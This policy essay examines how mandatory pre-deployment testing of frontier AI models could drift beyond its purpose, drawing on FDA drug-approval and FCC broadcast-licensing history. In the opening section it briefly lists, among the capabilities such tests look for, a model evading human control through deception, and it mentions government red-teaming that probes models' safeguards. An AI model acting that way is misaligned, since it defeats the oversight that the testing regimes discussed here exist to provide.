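# Preventing mission creep in mandatory pre-deployment testing of AI systems

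## What mission creep is and how a testing mandate can expand

Mission creep is the growth of a legal power beyond its stated purpose. Testing mandates, which legally require a product to be tested before anyone may sell, release or connect it, may be prone to it. Governments have long imposed such mandates on medicines and radio equipment, and people who propose them for artificial intelligence usually compare them to drug approval. The AI version would apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the time. The developer, an outside body or the state would test each model before release. Some proposals would also let a government block the release, and a 2026 dispute over the release of American models made that prospect much less theoretical.

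The tests look for a short list of dangerous abilities. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a proposal by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, gave four examples: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, mounting cyberattacks that could cause catastrophic harm, evading human control through deception, and producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals. To test for disinformation, an official has to decide which claims mislead, a judgement about speech that a test for weapons recipes hardly requires. A mandate copied from this list would therefore involve a political question from the start.

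Developers test their own models, and governments increasingly test them too. In the United States, the main public tester is CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department. Carvao (2026) reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. CAISI's staff attack a model as a hostile user would and look for ways around its safeguards. Companies have fixed weaknesses these tests found, which is probably the best argument for testing before release. Carvao also warns that a review without statutory limits, deadlines and rights of appeal can drift into a licensing regime.

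### Notification, deemed clearance and licence

The power a testing mandate gives an agency depends on what happens when the agency does nothing. Under a notification rule, the developer files its test results and releases the model. Under deemed clearance, the developer files its results and may release the model if the agency has not objected by a deadline. Under a licence, release is unlawful until the agency approves it, so the agency can block a model by not making a decision, and at least for a while it need not give a reason.

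In *The Permit Power Revisited*, Biber and Ruhl (2016) arrange American permits along a similar spectrum, from activities "permitted until prohibited" to activities "prohibited until permitted". They also warn against judging a permit by its name. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how US agencies act, defines "license" to include a certificate, an approval, a registration or any "other form of permission". A scheme that its sponsors call a certification programme can therefore still be a licence under the Act.

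Lighter forms of permitting can also become stricter over time. An exemption is a safe harbour: the agency cannot single out one exempt project and bring it back under regulation. A general permit, which lets a whole class of activity go ahead with little or no paperwork, lacks that protection. Biber and Ruhl point out that an agency can gradually add information requirements, closer scrutiny and performance conditions, and that at some hard-to-locate point a court may decide that the general permit has become an individual one, which requires the procedures for individual permits. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises the federal government on procedure, has therefore recommended that Congress consider specifying the type of permit system when it grants permitting power.

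### Four directions of growth

The scope of a mandate is what it covers, which questions the tester may ask, and what anyone may do with the answers. Coverage can grow when an agency redefines the regulated product, but it can also grow while the rule stays the same. Anderljung and colleagues suggested the amount of computation used in training as an initial way to identify frontier models. They conceded that their definition was not precise enough for regulation and wanted it refined over time. If a law fixes the threshold and computation gets cheaper, the rule will reach ordinary models that legislators did not mean to cover.

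A testing mandate can expand to more questions without covering more models. An agency that already has a model in its laboratory can easily add a test for bias, then one for advice to children, then one for political slant. Each addition may be sensible, but together they turn an assessment of mass-casualty weapons risk into a general review of the product.

A leverage condition is a demand unrelated to the test that an applicant must accept to get approval, such as a promise to invest domestically or to drop a lawsuit. Imposing one requires no new test. The legal scholar Richard Epstein attacked the permit power on broad grounds, calling it an "enormous power in the state", and Ruhl and Biber (2014) agree with that description in *The Permit Power Revisited*, the longer original of their article. Applicants will accept larger demands when approval is worth more to them, and it is worth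 a great deal to a company whose income depends on its next model.

Test data can also be used for purposes other than safety. Biber and Ruhl count it as a benefit of individual permits that a regulator can pool the applications and see a whole industry at once. That is a real benefit, but pooled safety files can also be used in a tax inquiry or a trade negotiation. The risk is greater with AI, because a report on how to defeat a model's safeguards would interest an intelligence service as much as a safety tester.

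A testing mandate can expand in three ways. An agency may read its statute more broadly than before. A president or minister may press the agency, publicly or privately, to use its power for some other end. Or the legislature may pass a new law. The remedies differ. A court can correct a bad reading of a statute, but informal pressure often leaves no decision to challenge, and opponents can defeat a new law only through politics or on constitutional grounds.

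### Telling creep from legitimate extension

Testing mandates should sometimes expand, because a law written in 2023 would not have covered dangers that were clear by 2026. To tell mission creep from a proper extension, it helps to ask whether the legislature authorised the new demand, whether it addresses the same harm as the original mandate, and whether an applicant could refuse it without losing approval.

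In a hypothetical case, a legislature worried about pandemics requires developers to submit each frontier model to an agency, which spends thirty days testing whether it can help people make biological weapons. The developer may then release the model unless the agency objects. In the second year, the agency starts testing for help with nerve agents too. In the third, a new director tells one developer that the agency won't object if the company's chatbot stops criticising the government's farm policy.

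The agency has no authority to require the nerve-agent test, because the statute names only biological weapons. But the test addresses nearly the same harm, and the legislature could, and probably would, authorize it with a one-line amendment. The farm-policy demand is a clear case of mission creep, because it is unauthorized and unrelated to weapons, and the developer cannot safely refuse it. The thirty-day clock does not prevent this, because the director can always find a pretext to object on day twenty-nine.

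Whether developers can refuse a demand matters only if the demand has already failed the authority or harm criterion. Developers cannot refuse the biological-weapons test either, because a mandate is meant to be compulsory. If the agency asks for something extra but still approves the models of companies that decline, the mandate has not grown.

Mission creep is harder to identify when the legislature itself expands the mandate. Suppose that in the fourth year, after a public debate, it adds a test for harmful advice to children, a harm the original law did not cover. Because the legislature authorised the test, this is legally an extension of the mandate. A developer who supported the original law because it was narrow may still feel cheated, and the theory of delegation gives that complaint some support.

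### Why agencies drift

*Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1987), the standard account, treats the political control of agencies as a principal-agent problem, in which one party must rely on another whose conduct it cannot fully observe. Legislators delegate to officials but have limited resources for watching them, so they cannot count on getting the policy they wanted. They can respond with oversight (monitoring, rewards and punishments) or with administrative procedures that steer officials in advance.

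A legislature can pass a law to correct mission creep, but *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) shows why this often fails even when everyone can see the drift. The paper's diagrams use two policy dimensions, but one is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the strictness of a testing regime is measured from 0 to 10, and the House of Representatives would like 2, the Senate 5 and the President 8. Each prefers outcomes nearer its own ideal, and they enact a law at 5.

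If the agency then runs the programme at 7, the President, who prefers 7 to 5, vetoes any bill to go back, so the drift stands. If the agency goes all the way to 10, all three want to rein it in. But the President will sign nothing below 6, because 6 is as far from the President's preferred 8 as 10 is. The correction therefore stops at 6 at best and does not restore the original bargain of 5. This simple model leaves out veto overrides and treats the contest as a single round, and its inventors grant that repeated dealings are more complicated.

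They conclude that effective limits must bind an agency before it acts. Legislators can set such limits through rules on evidence and burdens of proof, and by deciding who may sue and who can stop a decision. In 1977, for example, Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to compile a more detailed written record for its clean-air rules and to explain its intentions and their basis more clearly.

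McCubbins and colleagues also describe a less demanding form of monitoring, the "fire alarm", in which the people a law is meant to serve report an agency's failures and politicians respond. This may work badly for testing mandates, because the applicant is best placed to notice an improper demand but will need the same agency's approval for its next model. Large developers may not mind a mandate's growth. Biber and Ruhl observe that permitting costs often favour incumbents, who have already learned the process and can spread its fixed costs.

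All this assumes that the danger lies in officials departing from what politicians want. Horn and Shepsle's commentary on the 1989 article raised the opposite worry, that the coalition that passes a law must also protect its deal from later coalitions. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of statutory deadlines, explains how such "coalitional drift" happens. A new majority can repeal the law or, perhaps more easily, use hearings and budgets to have the agency carry it out differently without changing the text. Close political oversight can therefore keep an agency within its mandate, but it also gives a later majority a way to change how the law is applied. A narrow AI testing law that relied on friendly oversight to stay narrow could lose that protection at the next election.

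Neither theory does much to explain why the growth so often goes unremarked. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep, a related idea, as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Koops's longer abstract distinguishes creep from innovation by people's failure to acknowledge that the change needs discussion. This account fits the reuse of test data and the gradual addition of test questions very well. It fits leverage conditions less well, since the applicant is fully aware of them, although the public may not be. Koops also notes that the term is pejorative. Someone who calls a change creep is demanding a debate about it, so they still have to show which purpose the agency has left behind.

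### How American courts police an agency's scope

A developer who thinks a US agency has exceeded its statutory authority can sue, and the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) has strengthened the developer's position, at least on paper. The case arose from a monitoring mandate in which the National Marine Fisheries Service required certain fishing vessels to carry observers and made the owners pay for them. Lower courts upheld the rule under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required judges to accept an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. The Court thought deference "least appropriate" when the question is the extent of the agency's own power.

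*Loper Bright* limits agencies' power to interpret statutes much more than it limits Congress's power to give them discretion. Where the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave an agency discretion, a court only sets the boundaries of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. A law that orders tests for help with biological weapons leaves an agency little discretion, but a law that orders tests for whatever public safety risks the agency may identify leaves it a great deal, and *Loper Bright* would do little for a developer who objected. Agency actions that judges upheld under *Chevron* before the ruling also remain lawful.

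A further check is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must show "clear congressional authorization". The U.S. Supreme Court most recently considered it in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The President had imposed sweeping tariffs under a 1977 emergency statute that allows him to "regulate" importation and that no president had used for tariffs before. The Court held by six votes to three that the statute gave him no power to impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three reached the same result by ordinary reading of the text. The three who relied on the doctrine added that it makes no exception for emergency statutes, which would matter if a government tried to license AI models under one.

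The law professor Ronald Levin concludes in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the doctrine may now matter less than it once seemed to. It was already poorly suited to preventing mission creep, because adding one test question or one class of model will rarely look like a matter of vast significance, even though many such additions can greatly expand a mandate.

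Lawsuits are also slow, and a developer that accepts a leverage condition has little reason to sue because it gets its approval. One that refuses may wait a year for a ruling, while competitors could overtake its model in months. The tariffs began in early 2025, and the Court did not strike them down until February 2026. According to Levin, the government had by then collected more than $200 billion, and the President has since reimposed some of the tariffs under other statutes.

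## Drug approval in the United States

People who propose an "FDA for AI" have in mind the strict licensing system that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs today, which took more than half a century to build. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs from interstate commerce but required no tests or permission, so officials could act only once a drug was on sale. In 1911 the Supreme Court narrowed the law, holding in *United States v. Johnson* that it covered lies about what a medicine contained but not about what it could cure. Congress banned false therapeutic claims the following year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended fraud.

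### Safety tests and a sixty-day clock

In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that had saved many people with streptococcal infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. According to FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, the company released 240 gallons of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" without testing it for toxicity. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* reports 105 deaths. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none.

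The deaths pushed a stalled reform bill through Congress. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a manufacturer to file an application with evidence that a new drug was safe for the use on its label. The FDA could object only on limited grounds. If it did not object, the application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day, though the agency could extend the period to 180 days.

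The sixty-day limit constrained the agency less than the Act's text suggests. The Act did not specify which tests a company had to run. According to an FDA history of drug testing, officials could therefore delay a drug by asking for more data. A reviewer who judged an application incomplete could in effect restart the sixty days.

Reviewers also began to consider whether a drug worked, which the Act did not mention. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, quotes FDA Commissioner George Larrick's 1964 testimony. Larrick said that under a dictionary definition of safety, the agency would have had to take insulin and nitroglycerin off the market, so for lifesaving drugs it had to weigh effectiveness too. *Reputation and Power*, Daniel Carpenter's 2010 history of the agency, also finds that reviewers weighed effectiveness well before Congress told them to.

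Calling this mission creep needs some qualification. Congress had not authorised the FDA to consider effectiveness, but nobody can judge whether a drug's side effects are acceptable without knowing what the drug does for the patient. Seidman adds that the FDA could not demand evidence of effectiveness in an application, which limited the practice.

The paperwork for new drugs grew between 1938 and 1958, although the testing provisions barely changed. Seidman cites an official at the drug company Parke-Davis, who reported that the company submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 73 pages for another in 1948 and 430 for a third in 1958. The comparison is rough because these were different drugs.

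### Thalidomide and proof of effectiveness

The campaign for the next law began with concerns about prices in 1959, when Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry. Witnesses complained that companies were using exaggerated claims to sell dubious new drugs at high prices. Kefauver's proposals would probably have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe.

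Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the application, repeatedly told the company that it had not tested the drug adequately, and each time the sixty-day review period started again. The drug still caused harm because the 1938 Act let companies distribute unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. By Seidman's account, the company gave over 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors, about 20,000 patients took them, and ten American babies had deformities as a result.

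The Drug Amendments of 1962 included a rule on research use that would have addressed that harm. They let the FDA require animal tests before human trials, and they required researchers to seek their subjects' consent in most cases. But the thalidomide disaster also led Congress to adopt Kefauver's idea of requiring companies to prove their drugs effective. An article from the Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who argue that the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the American market.

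The amendments replaced deemed clearance with a requirement that the FDA approve a new drug before it could be sold. The FDA had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but if it missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market. Companies had to supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the law defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts.

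Congress also wrote a scope limit into the licence. The amendments list six grounds for refusing a drug:

- inadequate safety tests
- results that show the drug is unsafe, or fail to show that it is safe
- poor manufacturing controls
- too little information to judge safety
- a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works
- false or misleading labelling

If none of the six grounds for refusal applies, the government must approve the drug. Price is not one of the grounds, although complaints about price had started the process. A refused applicant can appeal to a federal court.

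The effectiveness requirement was an extension rather than creep under the criteria for distinguishing the two, because Congress debated it and voted for it. The law also required the FDA to review the effectiveness of drugs it had already cleared since 1938, and by 1984 the agency had found roughly a thousand of some 3,400 products ineffective.

### What the extension cost

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Peltzman counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a chemical formula that no one had sold before. Companies introduced about 41 a year between 1951 and 1962, and about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970.

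To find out how much of the fall the law had caused, Peltzman built a model of drug introductions without it. Drug companies, he assumed, want a stock of formulas that suits the market they expect, and each year they close part of the gap between that stock and the formulas they already have. This gives the equation

n = a + bX + cP − kN

where n is the number of new chemical entities in a year, X is the logarithm of prescriptions sold, P is the logarithm of spending on doctors, and N is the number of formulas already introduced. X and P are three-year averages centred two years earlier, because a drug took about two years to develop.

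He fitted the equation to 1948–62, which gave him only 15 annual observations. It explained 80% of the variation and accounted for nearly all of a sharp fall just before the law passed, from 63 new entities in 1959 to 27. He then put the later figures for prescriptions and doctors into the equation. It predicted 41 new entities a year after 1962, 25 more than the actual average, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

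The shortfall would be welcome if the missing drugs were ineffective. To test this, Peltzman checked whether sales of new drugs fell in their first four years, as they should if doctors found that a drug did not work. Sales hardly fell, either before or after 1962, so he concluded that Americans had wasted little on ineffective drugs. He estimated the net loss to consumers at about $330 million to $400 million a year, comparable to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions, but warned that these figures were only orders of magnitude.

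FDA officials replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the number of important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) were not persuaded. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, they noted that new chemical entities fell from 20% of drug sales in 1957–61 to 5.5% in 1967–71, which is hard to explain if only marginal products had disappeared. But they also objected that Peltzman's model left out the supply of scientific ideas, so his estimate of regulation's effect would include anything else that changed around 1962. Researchers might have been running out of easy discoveries, safety testing was becoming more expensive everywhere, and thalidomide itself had frightened doctors and companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought new drugs would have declined even if the FDA had done nothing.

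Grabowski and colleagues therefore used Britain as a control, since its drug companies were similar but worked under different rules. Peltzman had made a simpler comparison. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new entities as British ones in 1960–61 and 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. Dwindling scientific opportunities and fear of another thalidomide should have affected Britain too, so American regulation probably caused a large part of the decline. The baseline covers only two years, so I would not put much weight on the exact percentage.

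Peltzman's estimate of the benefit is weaker than his estimate of the cost. It relies on doctors learning from experience whether a drug works, but Seidman points out that they generally can't learn much this way without large controlled experiments. The FDA's retrospective review found about a thousand ineffective products that doctors had been prescribing, often for years. The two sides may disagree partly because many of the reviewed products were combinations of old drugs, which Peltzman's main estimate left out. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, defended the original finding and noted that presidents' economic reports cited it in 1975, 1987 and 1989.

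The pharmacologist William Wardell argued that there was a "drug lag" by comparing individual drugs sold in Britain and the United States, and FDA officials took his comparisons more seriously than Peltzman's economics. FDA staff told Seidman that one official who distrusted drug companies had enough power over heart drugs to stop approvals, and the agency approved no new cardiovascular drug between 1968 and 1972. Its managers removed some of the bottlenecks after they accepted that there was a problem. In the official's defence, one of the British heart drugs that Americans were missing was practolol, which its maker withdrew from general use in the mid-1970s after it damaged patients' eyes.

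Political oversight mostly made FDA reviewers more cautious. FDA Commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained that no congressional hearing had ever investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count. Patients injured by an approved drug can testify before a committee, but patients who might have benefited from an unapproved drug usually don't know it. This "fire alarm" oversight therefore did little to keep the agency's mandate narrow.

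### Emergency contraception

A closed list of grounds for refusal does not stop an agency from delaying a decision for other reasons. Plan B, a pill that reduces the chance of pregnancy after unprotected sex, went on sale by prescription in 1999. In 2003 its maker asked to sell it without a prescription, and the FDA's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favour. FDA managers overruled the agency's own reviewers and refused in May 2004, citing a lack of data on girls under 16. When the company proposed an age limit, the commissioner postponed the decision indefinitely. In August 2006 the FDA allowed sales without a prescription to women aged 18 and over.

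Individuals and women's health organisations, not the manufacturer, sued the FDA over its restrictions on the emergency contraceptive Plan B. In 2009, in *Tummino v. Torti*, federal judge Edward Korman found that the agency had delayed in bad faith and under political pressure, and had twice acted only to help an acting commissioner through Senate confirmation. He ordered it to make the drug available to 17-year-olds without a prescription and to reconsider the other restrictions.

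In December 2011 the FDA concluded that girls of any age could safely buy the pill without a prescription. Kathleen Sebelius, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, overruled it. In his second judgment, *Tummino v. Hamburg* in 2013, Korman called her decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent" and ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions. That June the FDA approved one version of the pill for all ages, ten years after the original application.

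The obstruction came from a Republican administration and then a Democratic one. Both times, officials presented it as a question about safety data, which the law allowed them to ask. The plaintiffs won largely because the FDA's scientists and advisers had put their views in writing, so the judge could compare the official reasons with the record. That protection matters for any licence, but enforcing it took two judgments and eight years of litigation.

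### Priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA, under Commissioner Marty Makary, announced a pilot programme of national priority vouchers for some drug companies, which would cut review from the usual ten to twelve months to one or two. According to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, a product has to serve at least one of five national priorities. Three are medical, such as responding to a public health crisis. The other two, domestic manufacturing and affordability, are not among the six grounds for refusing a drug.

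The programme grew quickly. *FDA opens national priority fast track* (Fierce Biotech, 2025) reported that the FDA had added affordability to the programme's priorities a month after the first announcement, and a legal commentary on Mondaq linked this change to the President's May 2025 order on drug prices. The agency planned to choose no more than five participants in the first year, according to *And We're Off* (FDA Law Blog, 2025). It gave vouchers to nine in the first batch, in October 2025, and had awarded 22 by the end of April 2026.

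These vouchers are not quite leverage conditions, because a company can decline to cut its prices and still get its drug approved. The FDA also says that the legal standards for approval are the same and that the usual review centre makes the decision. But months of extra sales are valuable, and reviewers' time is limited. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes an agency still short of staff after the mass departures of 2025. Faster reviews for favoured companies could therefore easily delay reviews for the others. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) notes concern that companies which met President Trump's demands, for instance on prices, got preferential treatment. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, criticised the speed itself, calling the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers"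 (RAPS, *DIA: Former OND head criticizes CNPV program*, 2026).

By November 2026 the programme had apparently stopped. The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May. McGovern relays a Reuters report that the agency has shelved the pilot, keeping applications open without moving them forward, but the health department says the pilot is continuing. The FDA has approved 12 of the 22 drugs, five of them after Makary left. Career scientists again control the timetable for the nine still in the programme.

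The FDA set up the pilot on its own initiative, whereas Congress had written the earlier voucher schemes into law. A change of leadership was therefore enough to stop the pilot, and the next commissioner could restart it just as easily. The White House withdrew its FDA nominee in November, and Gardner (2026), in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*, expects a Democratic-controlled Congress to choose the agency's next leader.

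### Limits on what the FDA may regulate

Congress has sometimes exempted whole classes of products from the mandate. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 treats vitamins and herbal products as a kind of food, so their makers need no approval. For most ingredients that were not on sale before October 1994, the maker must notify the FDA 75 days before selling them. Apart from this requirement, the agency has to show that a supplement is unsafe before removing it from the market.

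This limit has held for 32 years, but it has let harmful products stay on sale for longer. The FDA did not ban ephedra, a stimulant herb, until 2004, after many reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths. Mulligan also points out that people turn to unproven remedies outside the FDA's jurisdiction while they wait for it to approve a treatment.

Congress passed the practice-of-medicine clause in 1997 as section 396 of Title 21. It bars the FDA from using the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to "limit or interfere with" a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer any legally marketed device to a patient for any condition. The FDA controls what a manufacturer may sell and claim, and the doctor decides how to use the product. The clause covers only devices, although the FDA has long followed a similar policy for drugs.

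The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, a residential school in Massachusetts for people with severe disabilities, used electric shocks to stop some residents from injuring themselves or others. In 2020 the FDA banned shock devices for that purpose but left them legal for other uses, such as helping people stop smoking. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down the ban in 2021 by two votes to one, ruling that banning a single use of a legal device interfered with the practice of medicine.

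Congress reversed the result in December 2022, about 18 months after the court's ruling. It let the FDA ban a device for particular uses and provided that a device would not count as legally marketed for a banned use. Apart from this exception, the clause still protects doctors who use a device in ways that the FDA has not approved. The FDA proposed the shock-device ban again in 2024.

The FDA made a similar but larger claim over tobacco in 1996, when it declared that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. For decades it had told Congress that it had no such authority. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.*, decided in 2000, the Supreme Court rejected the claim by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that if the FDA had this authority, it would have to ban cigarettes because it could never find them safe, but Congress had passed six tobacco laws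 since 1965 on the assumption that they would stay on sale. The case later became a foundation of the major questions doctrine.

That limit held for nine years, until the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the FDA power over tobacco, including review of new products before sale. The Act also forbade the agency to ban all cigarettes or cut their nicotine to zero. I think this is the best outcome among these cases, because the agency got the power only after a public debate, and the law that granted it also limited it.

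Diagnostic tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself were in a more uncertain position. For decades the FDA had maintained that these tests were medical devices under a 1976 law, but it mostly chose not to enforce the requirements. Like the holders of Biber and Ruhl's general permits, the laboratories had no firm protection if the agency changed this policy, as it did in May 2024 with a rule that would have phased out the leniency over four years.

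Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, struck down the rule on 31 March 2025. He held that these tests are services that professionals perform, not devices. Under *Loper Bright*, he owed the FDA's reading no deference. The government did not appeal, and the FDA restored the old wording that September. The limit has held for 20 months, too short a time to say much about whether it will last. Congress could still bring the tests under the FDA's authority, as it did with tobacco.

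### Review deadlines and expiry dates

Deadlines have worked only when the FDA had a reason to meet them. The 180-day deadline in the 1962 amendments became largely a formality. In 1984 Congress set a 180-day deadline for generic drugs (copies of drugs whose patents have expired), but Mulligan notes that Congress provided no way to enforce it. The FDA rarely met the deadline, and by 2015 the median approval took 42 months.

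Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and in return the FDA commits to performance goals, such as deciding most standard applications within about ten months. Missing a goal does not automatically approve the drug, as it would under deemed clearance, but approval times still fell. When Congress extended the same arrangement to generics in 2012, the median approval time at first rose from 32 months to 42. Mulligan's explanation is that faster reviews of new drugs benefited manufacturers, patients and the FDA, while faster reviews of generics took money from companies already in the market.

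Faster approval may have made some drugs less safe. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved in the last weeks before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. Mulligan cites another 2008 study, which found that the 1992 reforms brought large gains to consumers with little loss of safety. Both findings can be true, since rushed decisions could be worse than average while the programme as a whole still did good.

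The fee law lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, which it has done six times. The FDA's power to block a drug does not expire with the fees. Because fees pay for most drug reviews, neither the companies nor the agency wants them to lapse. Congress therefore more or less has to pass the renewal bill, and members attach other changes to it. The 1997 renewal included the practice-of-medicine clause, which narrowed the FDA's reach. The 2007 renewal widened it with new powers to order safety studies after approval and to restrict how risky drugs reach patients. The current fees expire at the end of September 2027.

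## Broadcast licensing in the United States

Congress gave the FDA a closed list of grounds for refusing a drug, but it gave the radio regulator one broad standard, "public interest, convenience, or necessity", and banned it from censorship. The standard and the ban are both still law. Under that standard, officials who began by dealing with radio interference went on to judge medical advice, sermons, network contracts and political balance. In November 2026 a federal judge stopped the regulator's early review of a television network's licences, which came after a comedian had offended the President.

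### Radio interference and the 1927 Act

The Radio Act of 1912 required stations to get a licence from the Secretary of Commerce, mainly to keep their signals from interfering with one another. A federal appeals court held in 1923 that the secretary had to license anyone who met the statutory requirements. Herbert Hoover, then the secretary, continued to limit stations by writing hours and wavelengths into each licence. Zenith Radio Corporation's licence let its Illinois station broadcast on 332.4 metres for two hours on Thursday nights, and only if General Electric did not want the slot for its Denver station. In December 1925 Zenith used another wavelength at other times, and the government prosecuted it.

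In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), Judge James Wilkerson ruled for Zenith, holding that Congress had withheld from the secretary "the power to prescribe additional regulations". He also asked what standard the secretary was supposed to use to divide time between Zenith and General Electric, since the 1912 Act contained none. The Justice Department soon came to the same view. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, describes the result as chaos, with broadcasters free to ignore the frequencies, power limits and hours in their licences. Almost 200 new stations went on the air over about the next seven months, and the Supreme Court later wrote that "nobody could be heard".

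Wilkerson kept the agency within its legal authority, as a court should, but afterwards nobody had the power to deal with interference, the original reason for licensing. Congress then replaced the narrow law with a very broad one.

The Radio Act of 1927 created a Federal Radio Commission and required it to grant a licence if "public convenience, interest, or necessity" would be served. The Act did not define the phrase. Section 29 denied the commission "the power of censorship" and barred any condition that would interfere with free speech by radio. But Congress regulated some content itself. The same section outlawed obscene, indecent and profane language, and another section required a station that gave airtime to one candidate for office to offer equal opportunities to the rest.

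The commission could take a station off the air by revoking its licence or by refusing to renew it. To revoke a licence, it needed one of the grounds listed in the Act and had to give thirty days' notice. If the station asked for a hearing, the revocation was suspended until the hearing ended. At renewal, the station had to prove that renewing its licence would serve the public interest. No broadcasting licence could run for more than three years, so the commission could wait for renewal instead of revoking. Congress kept this scheme in the Communications Act of 1934, which replaced the commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC also approves radio equipment, under a much narrower mandate. The censorship ban is now section 326 of Title 47.

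### The first lost licences

John Brinkley, who ran a hospital in Milford, Kansas, used station KFKB to sell medicine. Three times a day he read out listeners' letters on a half-hour programme called the "medical question box", diagnosed people he had never met and prescribed his own remedies by number. The druggists who sold them paid a fee on each sale, and those fees supplied $27,856 of the station's $37,901 income between February and April 1930. On one day that April he prescribed for 44 people and told 34 of them to buy his products.

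The commission refused to renew the licence, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in *KFKB Broadcasting Ass'n v. Federal Radio Commission* (1931). The judges reasoned that because frequencies were scarce, the commission had to consider "the character and quality of the service", and that a station's past programmes were good evidence of its future ones. Brinkley objected that this was censorship. The court answered that censorship meant scrutinising a programme before its release, and the commission had only taken note of what the station had already aired.

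The ban on censorship had little effect if it applied only before a programme aired. A station that had to renew its licence every three years would avoid anything that might put its licence at risk, so a regulator that judged past programmes also influenced future ones. The Supreme Court nevertheless accepted the distinction between censoring programmes in advance and reviewing them after broadcast in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), a case about a radio broadcast of George Carlin's monologue "Filthy Words".

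Brinkley's was an easy case because his broadcasts endangered patients. Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister in Los Angeles, used his church's station for sermons and attacks on public figures. After hearing ninety witnesses, the commission refused to renew the station's license, against its own examiner's recommendation. It did so partly because Shuler had attacked the Catholic Church and was "sensational rather than instructive", and partly because courts had twice convicted him of trying to obstruct justice in his radio talks.

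In *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Commission* (1932), the same appeals court agreed that the First Amendment forbids restraints on speech before publication. But it held that the government could refuse to renew the licence of someone who had used it "to broadcast defamatory and untrue matter". In the court's view, Shuler could go on criticising whomever he liked, but he had no right to a radio channel for doing so.

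Five years after Congress set out to stop stations from interfering with one another's signals, the commission had taken Shuler, a preacher, off the air largely because of what he said. Other laws already dealt with much of the harm in both cases. Kansas had revoked Brinkley's medical licence in 1930, and anyone Shuler defamed could sue him.

### Network contracts and the Fairness Doctrine

Networks such as NBC did not need a licence to supply programmes to other stations, so the FCC could not regulate that business directly. In 1941 it announced that it would refuse a licence to any station whose contract with a network contained certain terms, such as a promise to carry no other network's programmes. NBC sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against it by five votes to two in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the FCC's role went beyond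 supervising radio traffic, because the Act also gave it "the burden of determining the composition of that traffic". He found the public-interest standard definite enough when read with the Act's purposes. He also wrote that refusing someone a licence under that standard did not violate their freedom of speech, since radio could not accommodate everyone who wanted to use it.

Frankfurter did set a limit, writing that Congress had not authorised the FCC to choose among applicants by their "political, economic or social views". Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, thought the Court was giving the agency a power over networks that Congress had withheld. His warning has held up fairly well, because the technique of reaching an unlicensed company through its licensed customers proved useful again in 2025.

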